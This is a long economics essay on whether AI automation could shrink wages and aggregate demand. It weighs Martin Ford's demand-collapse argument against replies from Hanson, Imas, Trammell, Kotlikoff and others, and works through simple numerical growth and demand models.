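Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees about the labour share but is more hopeful about wages. In his model, AI can do any task if it has enough computing power, and a worker eventually earns at most what it would cost to replace them with computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Human work would then be a tiny part of total computation, and the labour share would tend to zero.

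Restrepo argues, however, that total wages never fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone. He acknowledges that the argument fails if workers in the zone need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

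That exception explains why the two models seem to disagree. Restrepo's guarantee starts from an economy with no computing power, where people do all the work. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers with no machines would each produce 0.5, exactly what they earn after the collapse. Their starting wage of 1.40 depends on capital, and to return to the old way of working they would have to rent that capital at 0.50 a unit, about three times the original price. Most workers today also use equipment and buildings that belong to someone else, so Restrepo's guarantee does not protect their present wages. It does suggest that workers who own some capital would be better protected.

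### Goods that people value because a person made them

Both models allow for work that people keep for themselves. Korinek and Suh give the example of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Imas thinks this kind of work could be much broader. His "relational sector" covers goods and services that buyers value more because a person was involved. A doctor's job might qualify even if AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, as long as patients would pay extra to have a person do those things. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), an essay by Imas, treats Starbucks as an early test, since the technology to remove workers from coffee shops has existed for years.

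In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues offered people an art print for real money, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When the print was the only copy, people paid much more for the human one. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that the premium for human work shrinks when one person's work reaches many buyers.

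Trammell examines this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing that even a mild taste for human work could be enough to keep the labour share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, people tire of machine-made goods, whose price falls faster than their quantity rises. At K = 2, human work receives 12 per cent of spending. At K = 5 it receives 52 per cent, and at K = 10 it receives 99 per cent.

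Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because machines will also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 per cent.

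He adds that enjoying human work takes time. Someone who spends an evening listening to a human musician gives up other ways to spend it, and gives up more as machine-made entertainment improves. Money that people stop spending on ordinary goods could also go to other scarce things, such as natural beaches.

The Mongolian example is good evidence that new goods keep people from running out of things to buy, but weaker evidence about human work. For most of that millennium, the new goods also needed human labour, and people had little reason to pay extra for it. Trammell told Patel that the outcome "could go either way", and Imas stressed that nobody has collected the data needed to settle the question, such as how much more patients would pay for a human doctor.

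Trammell's essay is also about the labour share, and he takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall, so Ford's wage premise does not follow even if Trammell is right. If Imas is right, the premise could still hold for most people, because the money might go to a few famous performers.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment in June 2026 with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

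Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

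Firms mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing existing workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear in those where people mainly used it to help with their own work. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs had already boomed and then declined around the pandemic. When the team compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 9 percentage points rather than 18. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey than in the ADP data. But it kept widening into 2026, long after the pandemic boom had reversed, so the boom is unlikely to explain all of it.

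SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment in the payroll data, most of the gap remained. But hiring rates in those data have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure, so AI is unlikely to be the only reason that young people struggle to find work.

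Ford predicted part of this pattern in 2009, when his list of warning signs included poor prospects for recent graduates as automation and offshoring hit entry-level jobs. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and usually earn less than their older colleagues, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on total wages.

A falling labour share would fit Ford's argument, but economists disagree about whether the share has fallen. Patel said it has been about 60 per cent for hundreds of years. Trammell's Forethought essay cites Hubmer (2023), who finds that the American share has fallen in recent decades because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas cited research by Atkinson that finds no fall when the accounting rules are kept the same.

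A fall of several percentage points in labour's share of income would not reduce total wages in a growing economy. If the share fell from 60 to 55 per cent over twenty years, output would need to grow by only about 9 per cent, or less than half a per cent a year, to keep total wages the same.

Ford replied in 2009 that economists who study past data would notice the change too late, because exponential growth looks slow at first. Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario gives him some support, since wages in it also rise for a while before they collapse. The absence of widespread job losses by mid-2026 is therefore consistent with both Ford's view and his critics' view.

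## Who buys the output when wages fall

Falling wages shrink an economy only if no other spending replaces what workers can no longer afford, which Ford assumes in his demand premise. The other possible buyers are rich households, governments, firms and perhaps AI systems.

### Where the lost wages go

All the money from a sale becomes someone's income. When a customer buys a loaf of bread, part of the money goes to the bakery's staff, part to its owner and part to the miller, who divides it in the same way. A year's output is therefore worth the same as the year's total income. If output stays at 100 and wages fall from 60 to 20, the income of capital owners, who live mainly off assets, rises from 40 to 80.

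In February 2026 an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" spread widely online. In it, James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah imagined office workers losing their jobs while the owners of computing power grew rich (Brady 2026, in Fortune). They called the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, answered that Ghost GDP cannot exist because all output has an owner. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, somebody owns what it produces and earns the revenue. If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 per cent, capital owners receive the difference, spend some of it and save the rest.

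Albrecht is right about Ghost GDP, but the accounts also balance when an economy shrinks. If sales drop from 100 to 70, incomes drop to 70 as well. The accounting shows who receives the income from a given output, but not how large that output will be.

Estimates of lost spending also need care. An analysis summarised by Altiorem estimated that moving about 16 million American workers into insecure jobs would cost roughly $160 billion in wages and 1 per cent of GDP, even with no net job losses. But employers would keep that $160 billion, so GDP would fall only if less of it were spent on goods and equipment than before.

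### Say's law and saving

In 1803, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say gave the classic argument that there will be buyers for what an economy produces, which economists usually shorten to "supply creates its own demand". Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand* explains it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. By making shoes, Joe has something to trade for pizza, and if the two swap, each has bought as much as they sold.

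Once they use money, Joe can sell his shoes and keep the cash. Sally then has unsold pizza and will probably make less next week. Followers of Say reply that Joe will lend his savings, perhaps through a bank, to somebody who wants to buy an oven. If people save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates should fall until firms borrow more. Keynes argued in the 1930s that this could fail, and that incomes would then fall instead, until people could no longer save more than firms wanted to invest.

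A simple economy without a government or foreign trade shows the difference. Suppose that workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend 50 per cent, as in the earlier example of the replaced worker, and that automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 20 per cent.

| | Before automation | After, if investment rises | After, if investment stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 56 |
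| Wages | 60 | 20 | 11 |
| Capital owners' income | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Consumption | 77 | 59 | 33 |
| Investment | 23 | 41 | 23 |

In the middle case, people save 41 and firms spend all of it on equipment. In the last case, firms still want only 23 worth of equipment, so sales and incomes fall until saving also reaches 23. By then, output has dropped by 44 per cent. Capital owners now receive 80 per cent of all income but are barely richer than before.

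The last column shows the demand collapse that Ford fears, which happens if owners save most of their extra income and nobody invests or borrows what they save. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes one way this could happen, in which the owners already have everything they want and lower interest rates may not prevent the collapse.

### The exchange between Hanson and Ford

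Ford and Robin Hanson argued about this on their blogs in 2009. The dispute began with a paper that Hanson had written in 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard model of economic growth and added machines that can replace people at any job. In the model, all output is either consumed or turned into more capital. The growth rate is

*g* = (*a* + *hn* + *mp*) / (1 − *k* − *m*),

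where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *n* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights *h*, *m* and *k* measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. Hanson set *a* at 1 per cent and *n* at 1.5 per cent, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35 per cent.

While people do most of the work, *h* is 0.25, *m* is 0.02 and *k* is 0.5, and the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once machines can replace people, the weight on labour (*h*) moves to computers (*m*), so *h* falls to 0 and *m* rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, because firms can build machines much faster than the population can grow.

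Wages in the model then fall as fast as computer prices, and may drop below what a person needs to live. Average human income can still rise quickly if people keep a constant share of the capital. Wages can also rise if customers insist on people for some services. With a weight of just 0.05 on jobs that only people can do, wages rise along with output, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

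Ford found this "quite counterintuitive". Wages pay for most consumption, so he thought no economy could grow while most people's wages fell sharply. He noticed that Hanson's model relied on investment to make up for the missing consumption. Ford objected that firms invest because they expect to sell to consumers later, and said that as a business owner he could think of no other good reason to invest.

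Ford also doubted that people could live on their investments. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn, and a company whose customers have no money will earn little. Share prices would rise only if investors expected the rise itself to give people money to spend, which he called circular.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that inequality might be unethical or politically dangerous but would not cause an economic collapse, since "producers can focus on giving the rich what they want". Products for an elite, he said, could support innovation and growth as well as mass-market products could. He thought Ford had confused the value of capital with the income it produces, and suggested a simpler view in which firms rent their machines and pay what each one adds to output. If only labour and capital earn income and labour's fraction falls, capital's fraction must rise, whatever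 happens to share prices.

In *Response to Robin Hanson*, Ford answered that the main problem was "how much total production is going to occur", not how people divide it. Leaving aside government and exports, production is consumption plus investment, and he expected both to plunge. Hanson's paper allowed for machines going from 25 to 75 per cent of jobs within four years. Ford described layoffs on that scale leading to mass mortgage defaults, and asked how a rising capital share would help people pay their mortgages. He wrote that cheaper goods would not save them either, because many low-paid workers would struggle with housing and health care costs even if everything at Wal-Mart were free.

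Hanson then conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that disruption implies falling production. Ford responded with a graph showing that American output was below its potential after the financial crisis. The graph is evidence that a disruption can reduce production, but that crisis began in housing and banking, so the graph does not show that automation would have the same effect. It also does not show that the loss would be permanent.

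Hanson's point about income shares is correct but does not settle the argument, because capital's share is 80 per cent in both of the "after" columns in the table. Ford is also right that a model in which everything sells cannot prove that everything will sell. But his own forecast is just as circular, because investors who expect a collapse stop investing, which helps to cause it. Hanson's investors can at least expect to have customers, because they own the capital and their own consumption can grow with output.

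### Rich households and governments

If investment stayed at 23 in the example, capital owners could still keep output at 100 by consuming more. They would have to consume 58 of their 80, or about 73 per cent of their income instead of 50 per cent. That would be a large change in habits, but it is possible in principle.

Ford did not expect it to happen, and in *Rise of the Robots* he repeated his argument about phones using cars. Hanson (2015) reviewed the book in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* and replied that wage inequality had grown across the world for centuries without causing a collapse. Ford had argued that America avoided one because households had borrowed since 1970 to keep spending, which could not last. Hanson answered that debt had grown much less than inequality.

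Economies have grown while inequality rose, but total wages were usually growing too, so this history does not show what would happen if total wages fell sharply. Hanson said he had bet $1,200, at 12 to 1, that the official measure of the American labour share would not drop below 40 per cent by 2025. According to Altiorem, the lowest reading since 1947 was 54.1 per cent, in early 2026. Hanson was right about the labour share, but because it has stayed so high, no modern American data can test Ford's demand premise under the conditions Ford had in mind.

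Hanson pointed to Ford's concession, near the end of his book, that the global economy might adapt by developing industries that serve only "a super-wealthy elite". Ford called this "the most frightening scenario of all". It is frightening because most people would be poor, but the economy would survive.

In a 2016 review of *The Economic Singularity* by the AI writer Calum Chace, Hanson wrote that an economy can do fine if average demand grows, even if median demand falls. Suppose nine people spend 10 each and a tenth person spends 110. The total is 200, the average is 20 and the median is 10. If the nine cut their spending to 5 each and the tenth person spends 255, the median halves, but the total rises to 300 and the average to 30.

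The tenth person has to find something to buy. When a blogger at Asymptosis pressed Hanson on this, he answered that people always get some benefit from spending more. Asymptosis' *Robin Hanson’s Reply to the Luddites* objected that a second or third Lamborghini does much less for its owner than a comfortable home does for a family. This is a good reason to think the money would do more good elsewhere, but it does not show that the owner would leave it unspent, since people do buy third cars, private islands and art.

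Moving from mass products to luxuries would also take time and have drawbacks. Ford pointed out that mass production lowers prices and improves quality. A phone factory cannot easily start building yachts, and some expensive technology might lose the many small customers who now share its cost. During the change, factories could close faster than new ones opened, so Ford's argument is stronger for the first few years than for the long run.

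How many people can be customers depends on who owns the capital. A post on Econlib restated Hanson's view of the far future, in which wages fall to subsistence but people consume far more than their wages could buy because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. This describes people as a group, and someone who owned none of these things would have only the subsistence wage to spend.

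Governments can buy things without expecting to sell anything. In the last column of the table, investment is 18 short of what would keep output at 100. A government could borrow 18 from capital owners and spend it on hospitals, weapons or research. It would need taxpayers or lenders, but they would not have to be workers. Ford left government out of his reply to Hanson, who he assumed would oppose involving it.

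### Firms that buy from other firms

In a forum comment about General Motors, Ford replied to people who thought machines could replace human customers. He argued that whatever machines use up in production is intermediate consumption, and that only people can buy the end product. He was right about inputs such as steel, but a factory robot counts as investment, which is part of final demand.

Suppose a mine sells ore for 20 to a steel mill, the mill sells steel for 50 to a robot maker, and the robot maker sells robots for 100 to the mine. The ore and steel are intermediate goods, so GDP is 100, all of it investment. The mine's owners earn 20, the mill's 30 and the robot maker's 50. The mine can pay for the robots if the other two lend it the 80 they have earned. All the output then has a buyer and all the income is spent, even though consumers have bought nothing.

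Ford used the same accounting when he told Hanson that production is consumption plus investment. He therefore cannot rule out investment by definition, and his case depends on his claim about why firms invest.

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an extreme case of firms without consumers. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, and together they could expand across the universe without anyone wanting either product. Alexander called an economy of such firms "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

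Alexander doubted that a closed loop, in which companies make steel and robots only for each other, would arise except by accident. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies, so all of them exist to serve human demand, directly or indirectly. People also funded the first companies, so they should remain the ultimate owners of anything those companies invest in. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop, but Alexander saw no reason why anyone would want to.

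The economist Robert Murphy argued in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016) that even an accidental loop was impossible. If a unit of steel always bought one unit of robots, he reasoned, the loop would earn no return. That is true if the robots only replace themselves, but if ten robots can mine enough steel to build thirteen, the owners earn a return of 30 per cent. Murphy argued more convincingly that somebody owns the iron ore and will want something in exchange for it, so the robots cannot multiply unless their owners pay people, who then have money to spend.

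Murphy also traced the price of every input back to what final customers will pay. Land suitable for grapes, for example, is expensive because people will pay for wine. Ford, too, believes that production ultimately serves people. But this requires only that some people want things and can pay for them. They do not have to be workers, and there do not have to be many of them.

### Growth through reinvestment

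Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. The owners reinvest 80 per cent of output and consume the rest, and 10 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 per cent a year.

| Year | Capital | Output | Reinvested | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
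| 5 | 371 | 186 | 149 | 37 |
| 6 | 483 | 241 | 193 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 689 | 551 | 138 |

The economy grows almost fourteenfold in ten years, even though nobody earns a wage and consumption is never more than a fifth of output. The owners who invest are the future customers Ford could not identify. They also have a reason to invest. If they only replaced worn-out machines, they could consume 40 every year. If they reinvest, they consume less than that in years 0 to 5 but more from year 6 onwards, for a total of 426 in the first ten years, compared with 400.

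The example depends on owners wanting more later. Someone content with 40 a year would stop expanding once they had it. But people also want things other than consumer goods. Jeff Bezos used his Amazon fortune to fund the rocket company Blue Origin. An owner might want to settle Mars, cure cancer or command an army, and spending on such projects has no obvious limit.

Ambitious projects can sustain demand only to the extent that the people paying for them want the result itself. Owners who want rockets for their own sake will pay for them even if the rockets make no profit. But if every large listed company announced that it would put its money into rockets with no prospect of a return, share prices would crash as shareholders who expect a profit sold.

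Savings must also go into new machines. During the financial crisis, Ford saw a television report about very wealthy people who had gold shipped to their estates. Buying existing gold builds no machines, and unless the sellers spend the money, the economy moves towards the last column of the earlier table.

Finally, resources must not run out. As land, ore or energy becomes scarce, an extra machine adds less to output. When a unit of capital yields only 0.125 a year, reinvesting 80 per cent of output only replaces the 10 per cent of capital that wears out, so output stays high but stops growing. Growth stops because of a shortage of resources rather than of customers, and output does not decline as Ford predicted.

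### AI systems as buyers

An AI system that orders chips for its owner's data centre is spending the owner's money, and the national accounts record the purchase as the firm's investment. Commenters who answered Ford on the forum argued similarly that whoever controls machines has to buy fuel, parts and materials for them, so more machines mean more purchases. As Ford said, fuel is an intermediate good, so demand for it cannot support the economy unless somebody wants what the machines make, but that person can be an owner who wants more machines.

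AI systems might also spend money of their own. Hanson allowed for autonomous machines that borrow the cost of their construction and repay it from their wages. If such machines bought films and cars, their arrival would resemble population growth, which brings new customers as well as new workers. Machines with other goals would still be customers, but for different goods. An AI designed to cure cancer, for example, would spend its income on laboratories.

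Slate Star Codex gives the example of a philanthropist who creates an automated charity to support mathematical research. If the charity held 0.1 per cent of the money in the economy, about 0.1 per cent of production would serve its goal and the rest would still serve people. If machines came to own most of the capital, output could keep growing while human consumption stagnated or fell, because the machines would be buying for their own purposes.

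## Economic models in which automation shrinks output

An economy without wages can keep growing if the owners of machines save part of their income and firms use the savings to build more machines. Economists have modelled two ways that output can shrink instead. The owners may save more than firms want to invest, so there is too little spending, or they may spend nearly all their income, so the economy runs short of machines. Only the first case matches Ford's demand premise.

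### How spending can collapse

Imas begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents self-operating nets, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and everybody can afford more fish. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no jobs left and earn nothing. The only remaining customers are the owners, who want 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

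His model turns this into a formula. Part of household spending, which he calls baseline consumption, does not depend on the year's income. The rest does. Workers spend 90 per cent of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20 per cent. Firms produce only what households will buy, so output is

Y = *b* / (1 − *c*),

where *b* is baseline consumption and *c* is the marginal propensity to consume, averaged over all income. With a labour share of 60 per cent, *c* is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. If baseline consumption is 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100.

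Automation then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent, and *c* falls to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235. Prices drop by 30 per cent, but households already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output is now 40/0.765, or about 52.

Output falls in steps. If firms kept producing 100, households would buy only 40 + 23.5 = 63.5. Firms therefore cut production to 63.5, which reduces incomes, and households then buy about 55. The cuts get smaller until output settles at 52. Total wages drop from 60 to less than 3. The owners' income rises from 40 to about 50, but it would rise much more if the economy still produced 100.

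Baseline consumption would have to double, to about 76, to prevent any fall in output. A smaller increase would be enough if the labour share fell less.

| Baseline consumption after automation | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 76 | 6% |

Imas doubts that output would fall, partly because the labour share would have to collapse first. The table supports him only if people consume a great deal more when goods get cheaper. With his own figure of 40, output starts to shrink as soon as the labour share drops below 57 per cent. The model's two main assumptions, that owners have nearly all they want and that nobody invests what they save, are better reasons to doubt the result.

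### Satiated owners

Economists call people satiated when they have so much of something that they hardly want more, even at a very low price. Imas takes the idea from the economist Luis Garicano, who uses artificial light as an example. In 1800, lighting a home took a full day's pay. By the 1990s, light was 40,000 times cheaper in real terms, but people did not use 40,000 times as much.

A reader who commented on the essay put the actual increase at about 13,000 times per person. If that is right, spending on light fell by about two thirds, which helps explain why lighting became a tiny part of the economy. But people who came to use 13,000 times as much light did not have all they wanted at the start. They also had money left over for other things, some of them new. Imas himself mentions air conditioning, international travel and video games.

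In a podcast interview with Empiricrafting, Alex Imas gave another reason to doubt that the rich will run out of wants. His research with Kristóf Madarász found that people value a good more as it becomes more exclusive. Someone who spends all day in virtual reality might still pay a fortune for an item that no other player can have. Such a purchase moves money to the seller but uses few resources, so it sustains demand only if the seller spends the money or somebody invests it.

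### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

The first version of the model has no investment, so whatever households save reduces sales. Imas then adds firms that invest 15 per cent of output. His results follow if baseline consumption is 23, since 23 + 62 + 15 = 100. After the labour share collapses, households would buy 46.5 of an output of 100. Firms would have to invest the other 53.5, more than three times as much as before.

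Falling interest rates would normally encourage firms to invest more. But savers can hold cash, which pays no interest, so a central bank cannot push rates far below zero, a limit economists call the zero lower bound. If firms still invest only 15 per cent of output when rates reach it, output drops to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Investment falls from 15 to less than 6, and the capital stock gradually shrinks in proportion.

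Output falls further when the model includes investment, because firms respond to weak sales by buying less equipment, which weakens sales again. Imas thinks it unrealistic for investment to exceed half of output unless many more profitable projects appear. But advanced AI could create such projects, since a machine that can do most jobs can also build factories, power stations and more machines. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, owners reinvested 80 per cent of output. The collapse requires AI that is good enough to replace most workers but offers few worthwhile investments.

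### Why a collapse is unlikely, and how a milder slump could happen

Imas himself thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects people to keep many jobs that depend on physical presence or trust, so the labour share should fall gradually. New products would give the rich something to buy and firms something to invest in. He also expects governments to act before output falls, perhaps with more social insurance, a shorter working week or a state investment fund that pays dividends to everyone.

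On the podcast, he contrasted this with the 2008 financial crisis, when assets that people thought were valuable turned out not to be. An economy with much better machines has more resources to solve its problems. He still thinks weak demand could keep growth below what the technology would allow.

The economist Tyler Cowen sees no demand problem. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), a reply to the "Ghost GDP" essay, he argued that remarkable new products would tempt people to spend even if they expected prices to fall. He added that lower prices would make people's savings worth more, that the US Federal Reserve could create money for people to invest, and that if AI companies earn billions, most people must be able to afford what they sell.

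Cowen is right that unsold goods cannot make anyone rich, but in Imas's model firms leave their machines idle, so unsold goods do not pile up. Cowen also leaves out that falling prices, while making savings more valuable, make debts harder to repay, including the mortgages of Ford's laid-off workers. Cowen's point about the Federal Reserve is stronger, because a collapse requires both private spending and policy to fail.

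*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) examines how much the effects of automation depend on policy. In its model, automation can cause a slump even if owners are not satiated and the labour share does not collapse. Owners value wealth for its own sake, which fits research on how the richest Americans save, and workers spend everything they earn. Automation raises the capital share of income from 40 to 43 per cent, and would raise output by 10 per cent if everyone stayed employed.

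If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output in the model falls by 7 per cent. Of an initial output of 100, workers buy 60, and the owners' consumption and investment account for the other 40. That 40 does not change. Workers still spend all they earn, but their wages are now only 57 per cent of output, so the 40 must equal the remaining 43 per cent. Output is therefore 40/0.43 = 93, and total wages fall from 60 to 53.

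If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Workers consume less at first, because their share of income drops before there are enough new machines to raise output much, but later they consume more than they did before the technology arrived.

The central bank faces two difficulties. Early on, automation reduces the demand for labour, so wages must fall relative to prices if everyone is to keep a job. Employers rarely cut pay, so the central bank must let prices rise instead. Later, once firms have bought most of their new equipment, weak consumption pushes down the interest rate needed for full employment. In one simulation, the rate on safe bonds starts at about 0.5 per cent and reaches zero after some years. Unemployment then rises and investment falls.

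Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they call their figures highly speculative. They also acknowledge that AI could speed up long-run growth, and that owners expecting higher incomes might then consume and invest more. But their model supports Ford better than Imas's larger numbers do, because a three-point change in income shares is far easier to imagine than a labour share of 5 per cent. It supports only the possibility of a recession that policy can prevent, which is much less than Ford claims.

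### "Robots Are Us" and the shortage of saving

"Robots Are Us" (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes the opposite problem. Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* partly inspired the paper. As Benzell recounted on Empiricrafting, robots in the novel can do almost everything, yet most people are poor. The society has about one robot for every hundred people and would need a hundred robots per person to make everyone rich.

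Each person in the model lives for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. The young work and save part of their wages for retirement. The old own the capital, live on it and spend it all before they die. Wages are therefore the only source of new capital. The economy produces "corn", which stands for anything that capital and software can make, and "prayers", which stand for services that need a person. Some of the young can choose between writing software and providing prayers.

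The trouble starts when software begins to last longer:

1. Programmers become more valuable because their work stays useful for longer. Wages rise, the young save more, and the economy grows.
2. Old software accumulates. Firms can use what they already have, so they need fewer programmers.
3. Programmers move into services, where they compete with the people already there, and wages fall in both kinds of work.
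4. The young save less, so the next generation has fewer machines. That lowers wages and saving again.

In a simulation reported by Imas, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. Wages fall by 25 per cent and the capital stock by 65 per cent, even though the economy has more software than ever. This fall in income is much smaller than the 48 per cent fall in output in Imas's example, partly because the extra software makes up for many of the missing machines. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement in software leaves people permanently better off.

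In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff restates the argument in light of generative AI. He writes that new programmers compete with "dead coders", because software written by people who have since died or retired is still running. For example, he says, once Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess, no one needed a better program to beat people. He also rejects the assumption, common in economic models of automation, that only people can invent new tasks. He argues that AI already helps develop new products and that few people can invent them anyway.

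Kotlikoff's argument is less similar to Ford's than his presentation suggests. He describes it as one in which demand limits supply, and in his subtitle he asks what happens when nobody can afford what robots produce. But firms in "Robots Are Us" sell everything they make. The economy loses the machines it needs because the young cannot afford enough capital for their retirement. Output would be higher if the old consumed less and left the money invested, whereas in Ford's tunnel, less spending by the rich would make the decline worse.

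### How low wages can keep an economy from growing

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, use a simpler model in which a robot can completely replace a worker. Firms buy robots whenever workers cost more, so wages cannot rise above a fixed level. The young save a constant share of their wages, so each generation provides the same amount of capital per worker as the last. Automation therefore limits the savings that fund further investment, and the economy stops growing even though each new unit of capital is as productive as the one before.

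An example shows the steps. Suppose that output is

Y = 6√(K × (N + P)),

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings, N is the number of workers and P is the number of robots. There are 100 workers, who save half their wages. Half of output pays for labour, whether people or robots provide it. Robots and ordinary capital each cost one unit of saving and last for one generation.

Before robots exist, output is 900. Workers earn 450 and save 225, which pays for the next generation's capital. When robots become available, the owners divide their 225 into 162.5 units of ordinary capital and 62.5 robots, the mix that earns the most. Output rises to 975, but wages fall to 300, while the owners receive 675 instead of 450 and spend it all. Workers can save only 150, so in the next generation output drops to 750 and stays there.

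The result changes if the owners leave part of their income to heirs who keep it invested.

| Generation | Output if owners leave nothing | Output if they leave 20% | Output if they leave 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| First with robots | 975 | 975 | 975 |
| Second | 750 | 1,155 | 1,560 |
| Third | 750 | 1,263 | 2,262 |
| Fourth | 750 | 1,328 | 3,104 |

If owners leave about 8 per cent of their income to their heirs, output eventually returns to 900. If they leave 20 per cent, it levels off at 1,425. Above one third, it grows without limit, because a unit of capital earns 3 over a generation and the owners put more than 1 of that back into capital. Total wages remain 300 in every case with robots, so inheritances can restore output without helping workers who inherit nothing.

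### Would owners and their heirs save enough?

Gasteiger and Prettner also tested inheritances and found that growth still stopped. When they assumed that parents care about their children's welfare, growth lasted only if parents valued that welfare more than their own. This result depends on how productive the machines are. With the values they use, a unit of capital earns back only about 0.53 units over a 25-year generation, so saving loses money and even generous families cannot build up wealth.

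Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Automation and Welfare*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. Before automation improves, a unit of capital in their model returns about 2.8 units over 30 years, or roughly 3.5 per cent a year. Inheritances can then sustain growth without limit if parents give their children's welfare a weight of about 0.26 or more. The model's returns are much closer to what investors usually expect.

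Kotlikoff and his critics disagree about whether people leave that much. Kotlikoff finds hardly any evidence in rich Western countries that people care about later generations as a whole, and points to the public debts and environmental damage they leave behind. Ghazanchyan and colleagues cite research in which about half of households planned to leave an estate. Both findings can be true, since a family can vote for public debt and still leave a house to its children. If a few families own most of the AI, total saving depends mainly on them.

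Kotlikoff accepts that some owners may have more than they can spend. He expects them to move their capital abroad, where their heirs will spend it over time. This could hurt the country that loses the capital, but the machines would still exist elsewhere. The world as a whole would face the shortage only once the heirs spent the money.

Benzell pointed out a weakness in his own result. As capital becomes scarce, the return on it rises, so a single patient saver, such as the Harvard endowment or the Catholic Church, could grow rich by continuing to invest. Such a saver would own more of the economy with each generation, until its investment ended the shortage. Imas called the original result a "Goldilocks" case because slightly more or less saving leads to a very different outcome.

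Even without inheritances, output can rise while wages and the number of machines fall. Ghazanchyan and colleagues reproduce an earlier model by Kotlikoff and Sachs in which machines become 35 per cent more productive. The wage of unskilled workers falls from 2.82 to 2.61 and the number of machines drops, but total output rises because each machine produces more. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that in some cases large innovations make later generations better off while small ones harm them, so a large advance in AI could be safer for the economy than a modest one.

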